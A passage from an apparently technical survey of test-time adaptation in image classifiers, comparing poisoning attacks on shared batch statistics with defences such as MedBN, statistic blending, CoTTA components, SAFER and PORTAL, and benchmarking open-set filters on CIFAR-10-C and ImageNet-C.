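| Frozen model | 72.9 | 72.9 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| EATA | 29.5 | 34.9 | 29.3 | 42.5 |
| CoTTA | 31.1 | 34.2 | 42.6 | 43.8 |
| ROID | 28.4 | 37.2 | 28.9 | 47.3 |
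| RoTTA | 44.9 | 58.7 | 37.5 | 53.5 |

ROID's error barely changed in the main CIFAR-10-C test by Su and colleagues, but in this study it rose by almost 9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 18 on CIFAR-100-C. CoTTA was robust in both studies. On ImageNet-C, no method's error rose by more than about 7 points.

Hoang and colleagues say the attack succeeds only against methods that train on randomly altered copies of each image, because the copies spread a mistake over a wider region of the feature space. But EATA uses no such copies, and its error on CIFAR-100-C still rose by 13 points, so the copies can't be the only cause. The attack also occupies the stream for a long time, which would break Su and colleagues' rule that the attacker can't monopolise the service.

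*Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that causes errors only on selected inputs. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time without access to other users' data.

The six attacks need different kinds of access:

| Attack | What the attacker knows about the model | Sees other users' images? | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Current weights | Yes, and their labels for some aims | One chosen error, or errors in general |
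| Rifat and colleagues | Current weights and adaptation method | Yes, without labels | Errors in general |
| Cong and colleagues | Adaptation method, and data like the training set | No | Errors in general |
| Su and colleagues | Initial weights, and probabilities for the attacker's own images | No | Errors in general |
| Hoang and colleagues | Labels for the attacker's own images | No | Loss of at least one class |
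| Nguyen and Nguyen | Initial weights | No | Errors on selected inputs |

### Which deployments are exposed

The most exposed system is a shared service in which one model adapts to images from many customers. The attacker can then reach strangers by using the service as any customer would. Some features add to the risk:

- Large batches put more people's images next to the attacker's. In the ImageNet-C tests with 5% malicious images, ten of them shared a batch with 190 benign ones.
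- Updates that carry over from batch to batch let the damage outlast the attack. Rifat and colleagues note that the threat from gradual poisoning disappears if the model resets often.
- A publicly available source model gives the attacker the initial weights that two of the attacks require.
- Returning full probabilities instead of labels tells the attacker more about how the model has changed.

Large batches also dilute the attacker's images. If an attacker supplies 1% of the traffic and the service shuffles all images at random, a batch of 200 contains at least one malicious image about 87% of the time. But only about one batch in 25,000 contains at least ten, the 5% share used in the tests. The danger is therefore greater where one customer can fill a large part of a batch.

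Systems that adapt to a single image and then restore the source model are much less exposed, because nothing passes from one user's image to another's. Wu and colleagues left such methods out of their study for this reason, and noted that they usually perform worse than methods that use whole batches. Adapting to one image at a time isn't enough if the model keeps its updates. Cong and colleagues measured the 34-point loss with ten images on a model of this kind.

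Keeping a separate adapted model for each user also helps, since an attacker who uploads images then spoils only their own copy. Similarly, to attack a car that adapts to its own camera, someone would have to tamper with the camera or put something in front of it. The separation is weaker in federated systems, where devices keep their data but contribute to a common model. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) presents a poisoning attack on federated systems that adapt a model for each participant.

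## Limiting the damage from inputs that pass the filter

An image that the filter excludes from the parameter update can stay in the batch, where it affects the means and variances used to normalise the other images. Wu and colleagues tested how much this matters with their targeted attack, designed to make the model give one chosen photograph a particular wrong label. They ran it in batches of 200 images against *Tent* and against a method that adds EATA's filter but not its penalty on parameter changes.

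| Malicious images in the batch | Attack success against *Tent* (%) | With EATA's filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, 20 | 45.7 | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C, 40 | 83.9 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C, 20 | 72.8 | 86.7 |
| ImageNet-C, 5 | 75.7 | 41.3 |
| ImageNet-C, 20 | 100 | 99.5 |

On both CIFAR benchmarks, the attack succeeded more often with the filter than without it. The filtering may not have caused the drop in success rate on ImageNet-C with five images. The attack works through the statistics and does not account for the parameter update, so changing the updates can disrupt it. Raising *Tent*'s step size fivefold without a filter also lowered the success rate, from 75.7% to 52.0%.

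The system could run the batch through the network a second time without the rejected images, but this removes only the images the filter caught, and malicious images often pass. In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) made 20% of each CIFAR-10-C batch malicious and applied the filters of EATA and *SoTTA*. At least 15% of the remaining images were malicious, because the model tended to be confident about them. The protections below therefore try to limit the harm an image can do even if no filter has flagged it.

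### Blending in the training statistics

No one can tamper with the means and variances from training once the model is deployed. Wu and colleagues mix them with the batch's own values. If $s$ stands for the training statistics and $t$ for the current batch, each layer uses

$$\bar\mu = \tau\mu_s + (1-\tau)\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \tau\sigma_s^2 + (1-\tau)\sigma_t^2.$$

One sentence in the paper defines $\tau$ the opposite way, but the results fit the formula. With $\tau = 0.6$, malicious images can move the mean only 40% as far as before. This also limits how far the model can adapt to fog, because 60% of each value still comes from clear-weather images.

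This didn't lower accuracy on clean streams. Accuracy on corrupted images was generally best at about $\tau = 0.5$, where it was up to two points higher than with the batch statistics alone, and it fell steeply above 0.7.

Their second countermeasure protects the last layers. They compared the statistics of all 53 batch-normalisation layers in a ResNet-50 with and without an attack. The statistics barely changed in most layers but changed a great deal in the last few. Using only training statistics in the last eight layers, on top of the blending, lowered the attack's success rate by about 40 percentage points with 20 malicious images on ImageNet-C. Extending this to the last 16 layers lowered accuracy on clean streams by about two points.

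On ImageNet-C, all attacks with 20 images succeeded without the countermeasures, and about half still succeeded with both in place. With 40 images, the countermeasures lowered the success rate by only about 20 percentage points. An operator also has to choose $\tau$ and the number of protected layers before seeing the deployment conditions.

### Replacing the mean with the median

MedBN, the method that Park and colleagues propose, changes how each layer computes its centre. It uses the median $\eta$ of the activations instead of their mean, and measures the spread around that median:

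$$\eta = \operatorname{median}(z), \qquad \rho^2 = \operatorname{mean}\big((z-\eta)^2\big).$$

In the earlier example of ten activations, eight benign values lay between −1.5 and 1.5 and two unwanted images both produced 10. The mean was 2. The usual median is 0.25, halfway between the middle values 0 and 0.5, and it would turn a benign activation of 1 into 0.17. The definition in *MedBN* picks the higher of the two middle values, 0.5, which gives 0.11. (A real layer pools thousands of activations, so its two middle values are almost equal.)

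The table uses 0.5. Its blending column assumes the best case for blending, in which the training statistics match those of the eight benign values.

| Benign activation | Without outliers | Mean | Blended, $\tau = 0.6$ | MedBN | Median for the spread too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.60 | −0.86 | −0.86 | −0.46 | −2.00 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.49 | −0.30 | −0.11 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.07 | −0.24 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
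| 1.5 | 1.60 | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

MedBN makes the two highest benign activations positive again, so an operation that sets negative numbers to zero leaves them unchanged. It doesn't restore their scale, because the two outliers still account for 95% of $\rho^2$. The benign values span 0.69 with MedBN, slightly less than the 0.73 they span with the mean. The average squared deviation is smallest around the mean, so $\rho^2$ can never be smaller than the ordinary variance.

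In the last column, the spread is the median of the absolute deviations, which nearly restores the original range. Park and colleagues found that this gave a strong defence but substantially reduced accuracy. This is probably because, for bell-shaped data, the median deviation is only about two-thirds of the standard deviation, so later layers would receive values about one and a half times as large as those they were trained on.

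### How much contamination the median tolerates

A single malicious value can move a mean as far as an attacker likes. Park and colleagues prove that the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as fewer than half the values are malicious. The proof covers the centre only, since one extreme value can still inflate $\rho^2$ without limit. A bounded shift can also be enough to change a prediction. The table shows how often the targeted attack succeeded on CIFAR-10-C when the model only recomputed its statistics:

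| Malicious share of the batch | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.6% | 42.0% | 84.0% | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| MedBN | 7.1% | 10.3% | 19.2% | 26.8% | 38.3% |

MedBN, which uses the median instead of the mean, can replace the ordinary calculation inside other methods. In each cell below, the first figure is the targeted attack's success rate with the mean and the second is its success rate with the median. The running average starts from the training statistics and gives each new batch a weight of 20%.

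| Attack success (%), mean / median | CIFAR-10-C, 20% malicious | ImageNet-C, 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics | 83.9 / 19.2 | 97.8 / 0.4 |
| *Tent* | 72.4 / 18.4 | 91.5 / 0.4 |
| Countermeasures of Wu and colleagues | 33.9 / 8.8 | 32.2 / 1.1 |
| Running average | 18.2 / 8.7 | 11.0 / 0.3 |
| *SoTTA* | 21.5 / 7.8 | 15.3 / 0.8 |

On CIFAR-10-C, a running average alone protected the chosen photograph about as well as the median did, and combining the two worked better than either. *SoTTA* also averages its statistics over time, which helps explain why attacks on it had a low success rate when it used the ordinary mean.

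The broad attack, which tries to raise the error on all benign images, shows the price of the median more clearly. These errors are for recomputed statistics, with the same malicious shares as before (20% for CIFAR-100-C):

| Error on benign images (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, no attack | 14.9 | 40.1 | 66.6 |
| MedBN, no attack | 15.2 | 40.8 | 69.6 |
| Mean, attack | 31.0 | 59.8 | 81.5 |
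| MedBN, attack | 22.3 | 48.6 | 69.7 |

On a clean stream, using the median raises error by less than one point on the CIFAR benchmarks and by about three points on ImageNet-C. With the median, the attack added almost no error on ImageNet-C but still added seven points on CIFAR-10-C.

The attacker in these tests knew about the median and optimised the malicious images against it. Park and colleagues also tried an attack that keeps the median of the malicious images close to that of the benign ones. It succeeded less often than the standard attack (7.5% versus 18.4%), so it adds little evidence of robustness. A better attack may exist, because a median responds only to the middle values and so gives a gradient-based search little information.

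### Limiting what the updates can change

Robust statistics don't stop harmful updates to the scales and shifts. An attacker who sends separate batches, as in the tests by Su and colleagues, never shares statistics with the victims, so all the damage comes through the parameters. Flat-region updates don't solve this either, because the crafted images that Park and colleagues examined already produced mostly small gradients.

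Su and colleagues instead tested three components of CoTTA. The first, augmentation, makes randomly altered copies of each image and trains the model to give them the same prediction as the original. A crafted image depends on exact pixel values, so random changes tend to weaken its effect.

The second is an averaged teacher, again with a weight of 0.999 on the old average. A single bad batch hardly affects it, but if an attack keeps the student displaced by a constant amount, the teacher moves half that distance in about 700 updates.

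The third is random restoration, which puts each parameter back to its source value with probability $p = 0.01$ after every update. Suppose every update pushes a parameter by the same amount $d$ in the same direction. Its expected displacement $D$ then follows

$$D_{n+1} = (1-p)(D_n + d),$$

and levels off at $(1-p)d/p$, or $99d$. Without restoration it would reach $1{,}000d$ after 1,000 updates. Useful adaptation is subject to the same limit.

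The ablation starts from plain entropy minimisation. Half of all the images come from the two attacks in the previous section. The figures are error rates on benign CIFAR-10-C images.

| Protection | Confidently wrong inputs (%) | Uncertain-looking inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, no adaptation | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Entropy minimisation | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| With restoration only | 29.7 | 50.7 |
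| With an entropy threshold | 46.2 | 35.9 |
| Threshold and augmentation | 24.0 | 20.1 |
| Threshold, augmentation and averaged teacher | 20.2 | 19.8 |
| All four | 20.4 | 20.3 |

(The table in the paper doesn't mark entropy minimisation in the restoration-only row, but without any updates there would be nothing to restore.)

With the threshold in place, adding augmentation reduced error the most, by 22 points under the confident attack and 16 under the other attack. Restoration alone reduced error much more than the threshold did against confident inputs, but much less against uncertain ones. Unlike the threshold, restoration also partly undoes the effects of confident mistakes.

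The averaged teacher lowered the error by only 3.8 and 0.3 points here, though Su and colleagues call it very effective. They added it after augmentation had removed most of the damage, so the table can't show what it would achieve alone. Restoration made results slightly worse when combined with all the other measures. The attacker also didn't try to produce images whose effect survives augmentation.

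The ablation does not include results for a clean stream, but comparing complete methods gives some idea of how the components affect error there. Without an attack, CoTTA, which uses all three components, had a lower error than *Tent* on CIFAR-10-C, and the two were within half a point on ImageNet-C. CoTTA's main drawback is the time and memory it needs.

Resetting the parameters every $K$ updates, which the ablation did not test, erases all damage to them, so damage can accumulate over at most $K$ updates. This works whether the harm came from an attacker, images of flamingos or the model's own mistakes, and the system doesn't need to detect anything. But a bad batch still harms the predictions made from it, and an attacker can start again after each reset.

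On a clean stream, each reset discards useful adaptation. If the model takes 50 batches to adapt to fog and resets every 100, it spends half its time readapting. Resets do less harm when adaptation would have failed anyway, as it often does on very long streams.

### Combining several views of an image

Augmentation can also protect the prediction directly. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, introduce SAFER, which fits around an existing method such as *Tent*:

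1. The system makes four randomly altered copies of each image. Every copy goes through at least one blur or other smoothing step, because crafted alterations often consist of fine detail.
2. The network computes features for the original and the four copies, which gives five views.
3. For each view, the system measures how strongly its features correlate with those of the other views, averaged over the whole batch. A negative average counts as zero.
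4. It drops the view with the lowest score and weights the others in proportion to their scores.
5. The weighted average of the predictions becomes the answer. The adaptation method also uses it in place of its usual prediction when it updates the model.

Suppose the original scores 0.2 and the copies score 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The system drops the original, and the copies receive weights of 0.25, 0.21, 0.29 and 0.25. If the crafted detail survives mainly in the original, this removes most of its influence. But the same weights apply to every image in a batch, so if half the images are crafted, the system can't drop the original for those alone.

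Koziak and Guo crafted images on a separate model and fed them to the adapting one. They used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three of the styles and tested on the fourth. The figures are averages over the four styles.

| Accuracy on PACS (%) | Clean stream | Half the images crafted | All images crafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tent* | 85.4 | 53.1 | 27.8 |
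| With JPEG compression | 84.6 | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| With a plain average of the views | 84.3 | 80.4 | 76.8 |
| With SAFER | 84.6 | 80.8 | 79.8 |

Simply compressing every image as a JPEG provided most of the benefit. SAFER's weighting was four points better than compression when every image was crafted, but less than one point better when half were.

These accuracies include the crafted images, and in the last column every image is crafted. They therefore reflect both resistance to ordinary adversarial examples and protection of the model, and don't measure how much SAFER helps other users. The same caution applies to the poor results for MedBN in this study. When half the images were crafted, *Tent* with MedBN was within about three points of plain *Tent* on every style, sometimes above and sometimes below. MedBN is not meant to correct predictions on crafted images, and its guarantee no longer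 holds once half the batch is crafted.

SAFER's protection largely disappears against an attacker who designs images with its random alterations in mind.

On clean streams, the loss in accuracy was below one point on average on PACS. On OfficeHome, a collection of everyday objects in four styles, *Tent*'s average accuracy fell from 63.2% to 59.5%. Koziak and Guo put the typical loss at one to two points on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, but *Tent* lost about five points on two of the four. A variant that gives the original view more weight recovered about two-thirds of the loss on OfficeHome, but it also reduced accuracy on fully crafted streams there from 51.7% to 33.7%. Five views require about five times the computation of one, for both predictions and updates.

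### Starting from an adversarially trained model

An operator who controls the training can instead prepare the source model with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images with their correct labels. Wu and colleagues reasoned that this exposes the model to disturbed batch statistics during training, so it should be more robust to them later.

Using adversarially trained models lowered the targeted attack's success rate on ImageNet-C by about 80 percentage points when eight of the 200 images in a batch were malicious. With 32 malicious images, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Blending in the training statistics helped these models too, lowering the success rate with 20 malicious images to about 20%.

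The loss in accuracy from adversarial training depends on the data and on whether the model adapts. On undegraded CIFAR-10 images, a standard network scored 94.8%, while three adversarially trained networks of the same type scored between 87.0% and 88.3%. *Tent* raised those scores to between 88.4% and 92.8%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, where the standard network scored 78.8% and four adversarially trained ones scored between 60.4% and 67.3%. On corrupted ImageNet images, the adversarially trained models were about ten points behind before adaptation and roughly level after it.

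Koziak and Guo tested an adversarially trained model that never adapts. Its average accuracy on PACS was 58.1% on clean streams and 57.8% when every image was crafted. A standard frozen model scored 80.1% and 37.6%. The attack therefore had almost no effect on the adversarially trained model, but that model's accuracy on clean streams was 22 points lower than the standard model's.

### Choosing when not to adapt

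Freezing the model prevents all of this damage but can leave it much less accurate than a model that adapts. In the CIFAR-10-C tests by Su and colleagues, the frozen model's error was more than twice that of every adapting method when there was no attack, and more than twice that of CoTTA and ROID even under the main attacks.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, propose deciding for each batch whether to keep the current predictions or use those of an alternative method. Their simplest rule is to obtain correct labels for a few images and switch to the alternative only if it makes fewer mistakes on them. If the two tie, the current predictions stay.

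In one test on PACS, the alternative predictions drew on mirrored images, and using them on every batch lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. A rule that used three labels per batch to choose between the two sets of predictions instead raised accuracy by 2.3 points, or 1.8 excluding the labelled images. The labels went to the images on which the two sets differed most. Labelling random images gave about half that gain. On VLCS, always using the alternative lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the rule reduced the loss to 0.4. On ImageNet-C, the alternative raised accuracy by 1.4 points, but a related rule kept only 0.6 points of that gain.

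The full method, PORTAL, can compare several sets of predictions and decides whether more labels are worth their cost. It groups images by the combination of labels the methods predict. Labeling an image on which all methods agree can't show which is better, so PORTAL requests labels for images on which they disagree. It stops when the labels left in its budget could no longer change which method it chooses, or when the possible gain is smaller than the cost of another label.

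Selection helps most when images arrive grouped by class. In that setting on PACS, recomputing the statistics and adding mirrored views lowered accuracy from the unchanged model's 50.9% to 22.6%, while PORTAL reached 51.3%. Where adaptation already worked well, selection lowered accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10-C, the unchanged model scored 57.5%, always adapting in this way scored 79.7%, and PORTAL scored 79.3% using about 610 labels over the 15 corruptions.

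PORTAL also reuses old labels, which can lead to poor choices when conditions change. In a simulated stream where the relation between predictions and true classes suddenly reversed, it requested no new labels and kept its old choice, and accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. Giving labels steadily less weight as they aged raised accuracy to 67.7%.

The greatest obstacle is the need for labels, since test-time adaptation is meant for systems that have none. A photo service might pay someone to label a few pictures per batch, but a car driving in fog can't wait for labels. Zhang and colleagues also left unknown classes and crafted images out of their main experiments. A labelled image from an unknown class, such as a flamingo, would count as a mistake for every method, so it would waste a label without favouring any of them. An attack that changes the prediction for one chosen photograph would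 usually go unnoticed, because that photograph probably wouldn't be among the few labelled.

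## How well the filters work in a common test

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. In June 2026, Li and Shelhamer compared SAR, OSTTA, UniEnt and SoTTA, none of which they had designed. Their baseline was Tent, which has no filter and which Shelhamer helped develop.

Half the images in every batch belong to unknown classes, and both halves have the same corruption at the highest severity. On CIFAR-10-C, each batch has 200 images and the model starts afresh for each of the 15 corruptions. On ImageNet-C, each batch has 64 images and a ResNet-50 goes through all the corruptions without a reset. OSTTA and UniEnt run on top of *Tent*. In the main comparison, every method uses a network with batch normalisation. SAR's designers advise against this, so these results may understate SAR's performance.

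### Accuracy and detection on small images

With corrupted house numbers (SVHN-C) as the unknown class, the results on CIFAR-10-C were:

| Method | Known-class accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) | OSCR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.7 | 77.9 | 79.5 | 68.4 |
| *Tent* | 85.3 | 70.0 | 82.7 | 63.7 |
| SAR | 85.5 | 80.9 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| OSTTA | 85.1 | 74.5 | 79.9 | 67.5 |
| *SoTTA* | 86.3 | 68.1 | 88.8 | 63.7 |
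| UniEnt | 84.6 | 87.2 | 61.3 | 77.4 |

The adapting methods differ by at most two points in accuracy but by up to 19 points in AUROC. *SoTTA* labels known objects most accurately, but it is worse than the unadapted model at telling them from unknown ones. It was even more confident about house numbers than *Tent* was. Gong and colleagues measured only accuracy on known classes, so this weakness could not show up in their main results.

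UniEnt's high AUROC fits its design, since it is the only method in the table that makes the model less confident about likely unknown images. SAR's AUROC of 80.9% is harder to credit to its filter, because Gao and colleagues measured 80.4% for recomputed statistics alone. SAR may have changed the parameters too little to do much harm.

To reject unknown objects, an operator has to choose a threshold, and Li and Shelhamer also measured how this affects accuracy on known classes. For each method, they chose the entropy threshold with the highest average of two figures: the share of known-class images that the model accepts and labels correctly, and the share of unknown images that it rejects. Tuning on four other corruptions gave the same thresholds as tuning on the test itself. With these thresholds, UniEnt rejected 89.5% of the house numbers, but its accuracy on known classes fell from 84.6%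 to 65.2% because rejected known-class images count as errors. SoTTA kept an accuracy of 73.0% but rejected only 44.0% of the house numbers.

### What each filter lets through

Li and Shelhamer also checked which images each filter accepted for updates. SoTTA's filter rejected 68% of the unknown images, UniEnt's 77% and SAR's only 9%.

Suppose a batch contains 100 images from known classes and 100 from unknown classes, and *SoTTA*'s filter rejects 68 of the unknown-class images and admits 32. The number of known-class images it admits is less certain, because the published table includes only those that the model also labels correctly, about 61 of the 100. If the filter admits the other 39 too, unknown-class images make up 32 of the 132 admitted, or 24%. If it admits none of those 39, the share is 32 of 93, or 34%.

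The model's overall accuracy narrows this range. *SoTTA* mislabels about 14 of every 100 known-class images, so at most 14 more can have passed. The share must therefore be between 30% and 34%. The same calculation gives the last column below.

| Method | Unknown images rejected (%) | Known-class images accepted and correctly labelled (%) | Unknown share of admitted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
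| *Tent* (no filter) | 0 | 85.3 | 50 |
| SAR | 9.0 | 81.9 | 49–53 |
| OSTTA | 52.6 | 52.0 | 41–48 |
| *SoTTA* | 68.0 | 61.4 | 30–34 |
| UniEnt | 77.0 | 68.5 | 21–25 |

SAR's filter leaves the mixture of known and unknown images almost unchanged. OSTTA's filter rejects more than half of the unknown images, but also between a third and a half of the known ones. UniEnt's filter is the most accurate, but it puts between 16 and 32 of every 100 known-class images into the unknown group, and the update then makes the model less confident about them.

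The contamination depends heavily on how common unknown objects are. If a share $k$ of the stream is unknown, and the filter admits a share $u$ of the unknown images and a share $a$ of the known ones, then

$$\text{unknown share of admitted images} = \frac{k\,u}{k\,u + (1-k)\,a}.$$

If the batch of 200 had only 10 unknown images and the pass rates held, about three of them would pass *SoTTA*'s filter, along with at least 117 known-class images. Unknown images would then make up at most 2.7% of those that passed. The rates might differ, though, because the filter scores images with a model that the stream has changed.

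The 68% is far below the 99.98% that Gong and colleagues reported for *SoTTA* in their preliminary check. They used a different network and uncorrupted unknown-class images, whereas the house numbers here have the same corruption as the known-class images.

*SoTTA*'s filter is a threshold on confidence, and the two shares in its row average 64.7%. The best confidence threshold should do at least as well, but the best one found in the threshold search reached only 56.7%. The search may have used steps that were too coarse near 100% confidence, or the filter may have scored images at a different stage of the adaptation.

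Methods that rejected more unknown images did not always label known ones more accurately. SAR admitted nearly everything and was still more accurate on known classes than UniEnt. *SoTTA*'s lead may come as much from its averaged statistics and its updates toward flat regions of the loss as from its filter.

### Similar and dissimilar unknown classes

The next table gives accuracy on known classes when the stream contains no unknown images, when it contains similar unknown images, and when it contains dissimilar ones. For CIFAR-10-C, the similar images come from CIFAR-100-C and the dissimilar ones are house numbers. For ImageNet-C, the similar images come from ImageNet-O and the dissimilar ones from Textures, both corrupted.

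| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C: none | Similar | Dissimilar | ImageNet-C: none | Similar | Dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tent* | 87.9 | 87.2 | 85.3 | 9.6 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| SAR | 86.5 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 31.7 | 31.0 | 29.8 |
| OSTTA | 87.7 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 40.6 | 38.3 | 35.2 |
| *SoTTA* | 87.7 | 86.9 | 86.3 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| UniEnt | 83.8 | 85.6 | 84.7 | 37.3 | 35.5 | 34.4 |

Dissimilar images did more harm than similar ones for every method on both datasets. This fits the earlier account of damage through the batch statistics. UniEnt did worst on the clean CIFAR-10-C stream and improved when unknown images were present, probably because it always splits each batch into two groups.

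*SoTTA* collapsed on ImageNet-C even without unknown images, just as *Tent* did, so a failure to screen can't be the main cause.

Unknown classes are also harder to recognise when they resemble the known ones. On CIFAR-10-C, UniEnt's AUROC was 87.2% when the unknown images were house numbers but 81.5% when they came from CIFAR-100-C, only four points above the source model. The AUROC of *Tent*, which doesn't filter, rose from 70.0% to 77.0%, so UniEnt's lead over it shrank from 17 points to less than five.

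The harder test in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* treated a fifth of the CIFAR classes as unknown. Every adapting method had an AUROC between 59% and 64%, compared with 47% for the source model. Recomputing the statistics, without a filter or parameter updates, gave 62.1%, so the more elaborate methods added very little.

On ImageNet-C with corrupted ImageNet-O images, no method could reliably tell the two groups apart. Li and Shelhamer found AUROCs between 41% and 50% for the methods in the table, and an FPR95 of about 96% or 97%. The source model's AUROC was 43.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This may be because ImageNet-O contains images selected for being ones that a standard ImageNet classifier assigned to one of its classes with high confidence. OSTTA had the highest accuracy in this test, 38.3%, but its AUROC was 43.0%.

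### How many unknown images arrive, and when

Li and Shelhamer next varied the share of unknown images in each ImageNet-C batch. In a separate test, they put one, two or three batches of only unknown images between consecutive batches of known-class images. One such batch makes 50% of the stream unknown and three make 75% of it unknown, so the last two columns below have the same overall shares of unknown images as the 50% and 75% columns.

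| Accuracy (%) | Mixed, 25% unknown | Mixed, 50% | Mixed, 75% | Separate batches, 50% | Separate batches, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tent* | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| SAR | 29.6 | 26.3 | 18.4 | 13.9 | 19.2 |
| OSTTA | 40.1 | 38.3 | 35.0 | 37.8 | 35.1 |
| *SoTTA* | 4.8 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| UniEnt | 36.7 | 35.5 | 32.4 | 35.7 | 32.5 |

Every method's accuracy fell as the share of unknown images in the mixed batches rose. When that share went from 25% to 75%, SAR lost 11 points, while OSTTA and UniEnt lost four or five. Detection did not always get worse, as UniEnt's AUROC rose from 47.2% to 53.6%.

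Li and Shelhamer conclude that the methods are sensitive to mixed batches and largely insensitive to batches made up only of unknown objects. The losses were small when the number of unknown-only batches rose from one to three: OSTTA lost 2.7 points and UniEnt lost 3.2. But this comparison covers only the range from 50% to 75% unknown inputs. Over the same range, the two methods lost 3.3 and 3.1 points with mixed batches, so it made almost no difference to them whether the unknown objects were mixed in or kept in separate batches.

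When known-class and unknown images arrive in separate batches, the unknown images can't distort the statistics of a known-class batch. The similar results for OSTTA and UniEnt therefore suggest that changes to the model's parameters caused most of the loss from adding more unknown images.

SAR's accuracy was erratic. With separate batches, it was 13.9% with one unknown-only batch, 21.4% with two and 19.2% with three. With half the images unknown, it is 31.0% in one of the paper's tables and 26.3% in another for what appears to be the same setting, so differences of a few points between SAR's results mean little.

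### Networks without shared statistics

Group and layer normalisation, the kinds recommended for SAR, compute their statistics within a single image. Li and Shelhamer tested SAR with all three kinds of normalisation layer on ImageNet-C and corrupted ImageNet-O images. Each cell gives the results for 25%, 50% and 75% unknown images.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | OSCR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
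| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 29.6 / 26.3 / 18.4 | 41.4 / 41.1 / 43.8 | 17.9 / 14.4 / 13.5 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 35.3 / 30.2 / 28.7 | 51.3 / 51.7 / 52.9 | 22.9 / 19.8 / 17.9 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 54.4 / 53.7 / 55.6 | 69.3 / 68.5 / 71.0 | 44.2 / 43.6 / 38.6 |

The paper calls layer normalisation the most stable in one passage and group normalisation the most stable in another. In its table, accuracy varied by 1.9 points with layer normalisation, 6.6 with group normalisation and 11.2 with batch normalisation. But the transformer, which uses layer normalisation, lost 5.5 points of OSCR between the lowest and highest share of unknown images, slightly more than either of the other two networks.

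The transformer also has a different architecture, so its normalisation layers may not be the reason for its higher scores. The two ResNets are a fairer comparison, and the one with group normalisation was 4 to 10 points more accurate than the one with batch normalisation. The gap was largest when 75% of the images were unknown.

Some of this stability may come from SAR adapting the model very little. With group normalisation, SAR scored 31.4% whether one, two or three separate batches of unknown images arrived in a row. That is close to the 30.6% that an unadapted ResNet-50 without batch normalisation scored on ImageNet-C in the *SEVA* experiments, though the two networks may not be comparable.

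### Changing the output instead of the filter

With softmax outputs, the model has to favour some class even when none fits. Li and Shelhamer propose a baseline that removes this constraint. It passes each class's raw score $s_c$ separately through the sigmoid function,

$$q_c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_c}},$$

and all the resulting probabilities can be low at once.

Suppose a model gives an image of a pedestrian in fog scores of 2, −1 and −2 for the classes "pedestrian", "road sign" and "car", and gives an image of a flamingo scores of −1, −4 and −5. The differences between the scores are the same in both images, so the softmax confidence is 94% for both. With sigmoid outputs, the highest probability is 88% for the pedestrian and 27% for the flamingo.

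The change also affects entropy minimisation. Each class now has its own entropy, $h(q) = -q \log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$, and

$$\frac{dh}{ds} = -s\,q(1-q).$$

This is the earlier two-class formula, applied to each class separately. An update raises scores above zero and lowers scores below zero. The pedestrian's leading score goes up with a strength of 0.21, while the flamingo's goes down with a strength of 0.20. The model can therefore become more certain that the flamingo belongs to none of its classes. Other images' updates may outweigh this effect, but it is a plausible explanation for the results.

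On CIFAR-10-C with house numbers, sigmoid outputs raised *Tent*'s AUROC from 70.0% to 83.0% and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. They raised SAR's AUROC from 80.9% to 83.4%. Even without a filter, *Tent* with sigmoid outputs detected unknown objects better than every method in the main comparison except UniEnt.

The operator has to use the largest probability as the score, since entropy no longer works well. A class probability near zero has low entropy, just like one near 100%, so an image that clearly belongs to no class can score as low as one that clearly belongs to a class. With the best threshold for each score, the average of known-class accuracy and the unknown rejection rate was 74.8% for the largest probability and 61.4% for entropy.

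The method also requires training data, because the last layer has to learn the new output before deployment. This training left accuracy on undegraded CIFAR-10 images unchanged, but without it accuracy fell from 93.9% to 89.3%. When running, the method uses about 2% more memory and adds no noticeable time per batch.

Sigmoid outputs did not prevent the collapse on ImageNet-C. *Tent*'s accuracy with similar unknown images rose from 5.6% to 7.0%, less than half the same model's accuracy without adaptation. On artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, sigmoid outputs raised *Tent*'s AUROC from 51.4% to 56.6% but lowered its accuracy from 41.0% to 33.3%.

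### Artistic renditions reverse the ranking

Those renditions come from ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of ImageNet's classes as paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys and so on. Li and Shelhamer mixed them with ImageNet-O images and found almost the opposite ranking from CIFAR-10-C:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tent* | 41.0 | 51.4 | 95.2 |
| EATA | 43.8 | 50.8 | 97.5 |
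| OSTTA | 41.3 | 50.9 | 95.8 |
| UniEnt | 39.5 | 39.2 | 99.2 |
| *SoTTA* | 38.8 | 78.0 | 34.4 |

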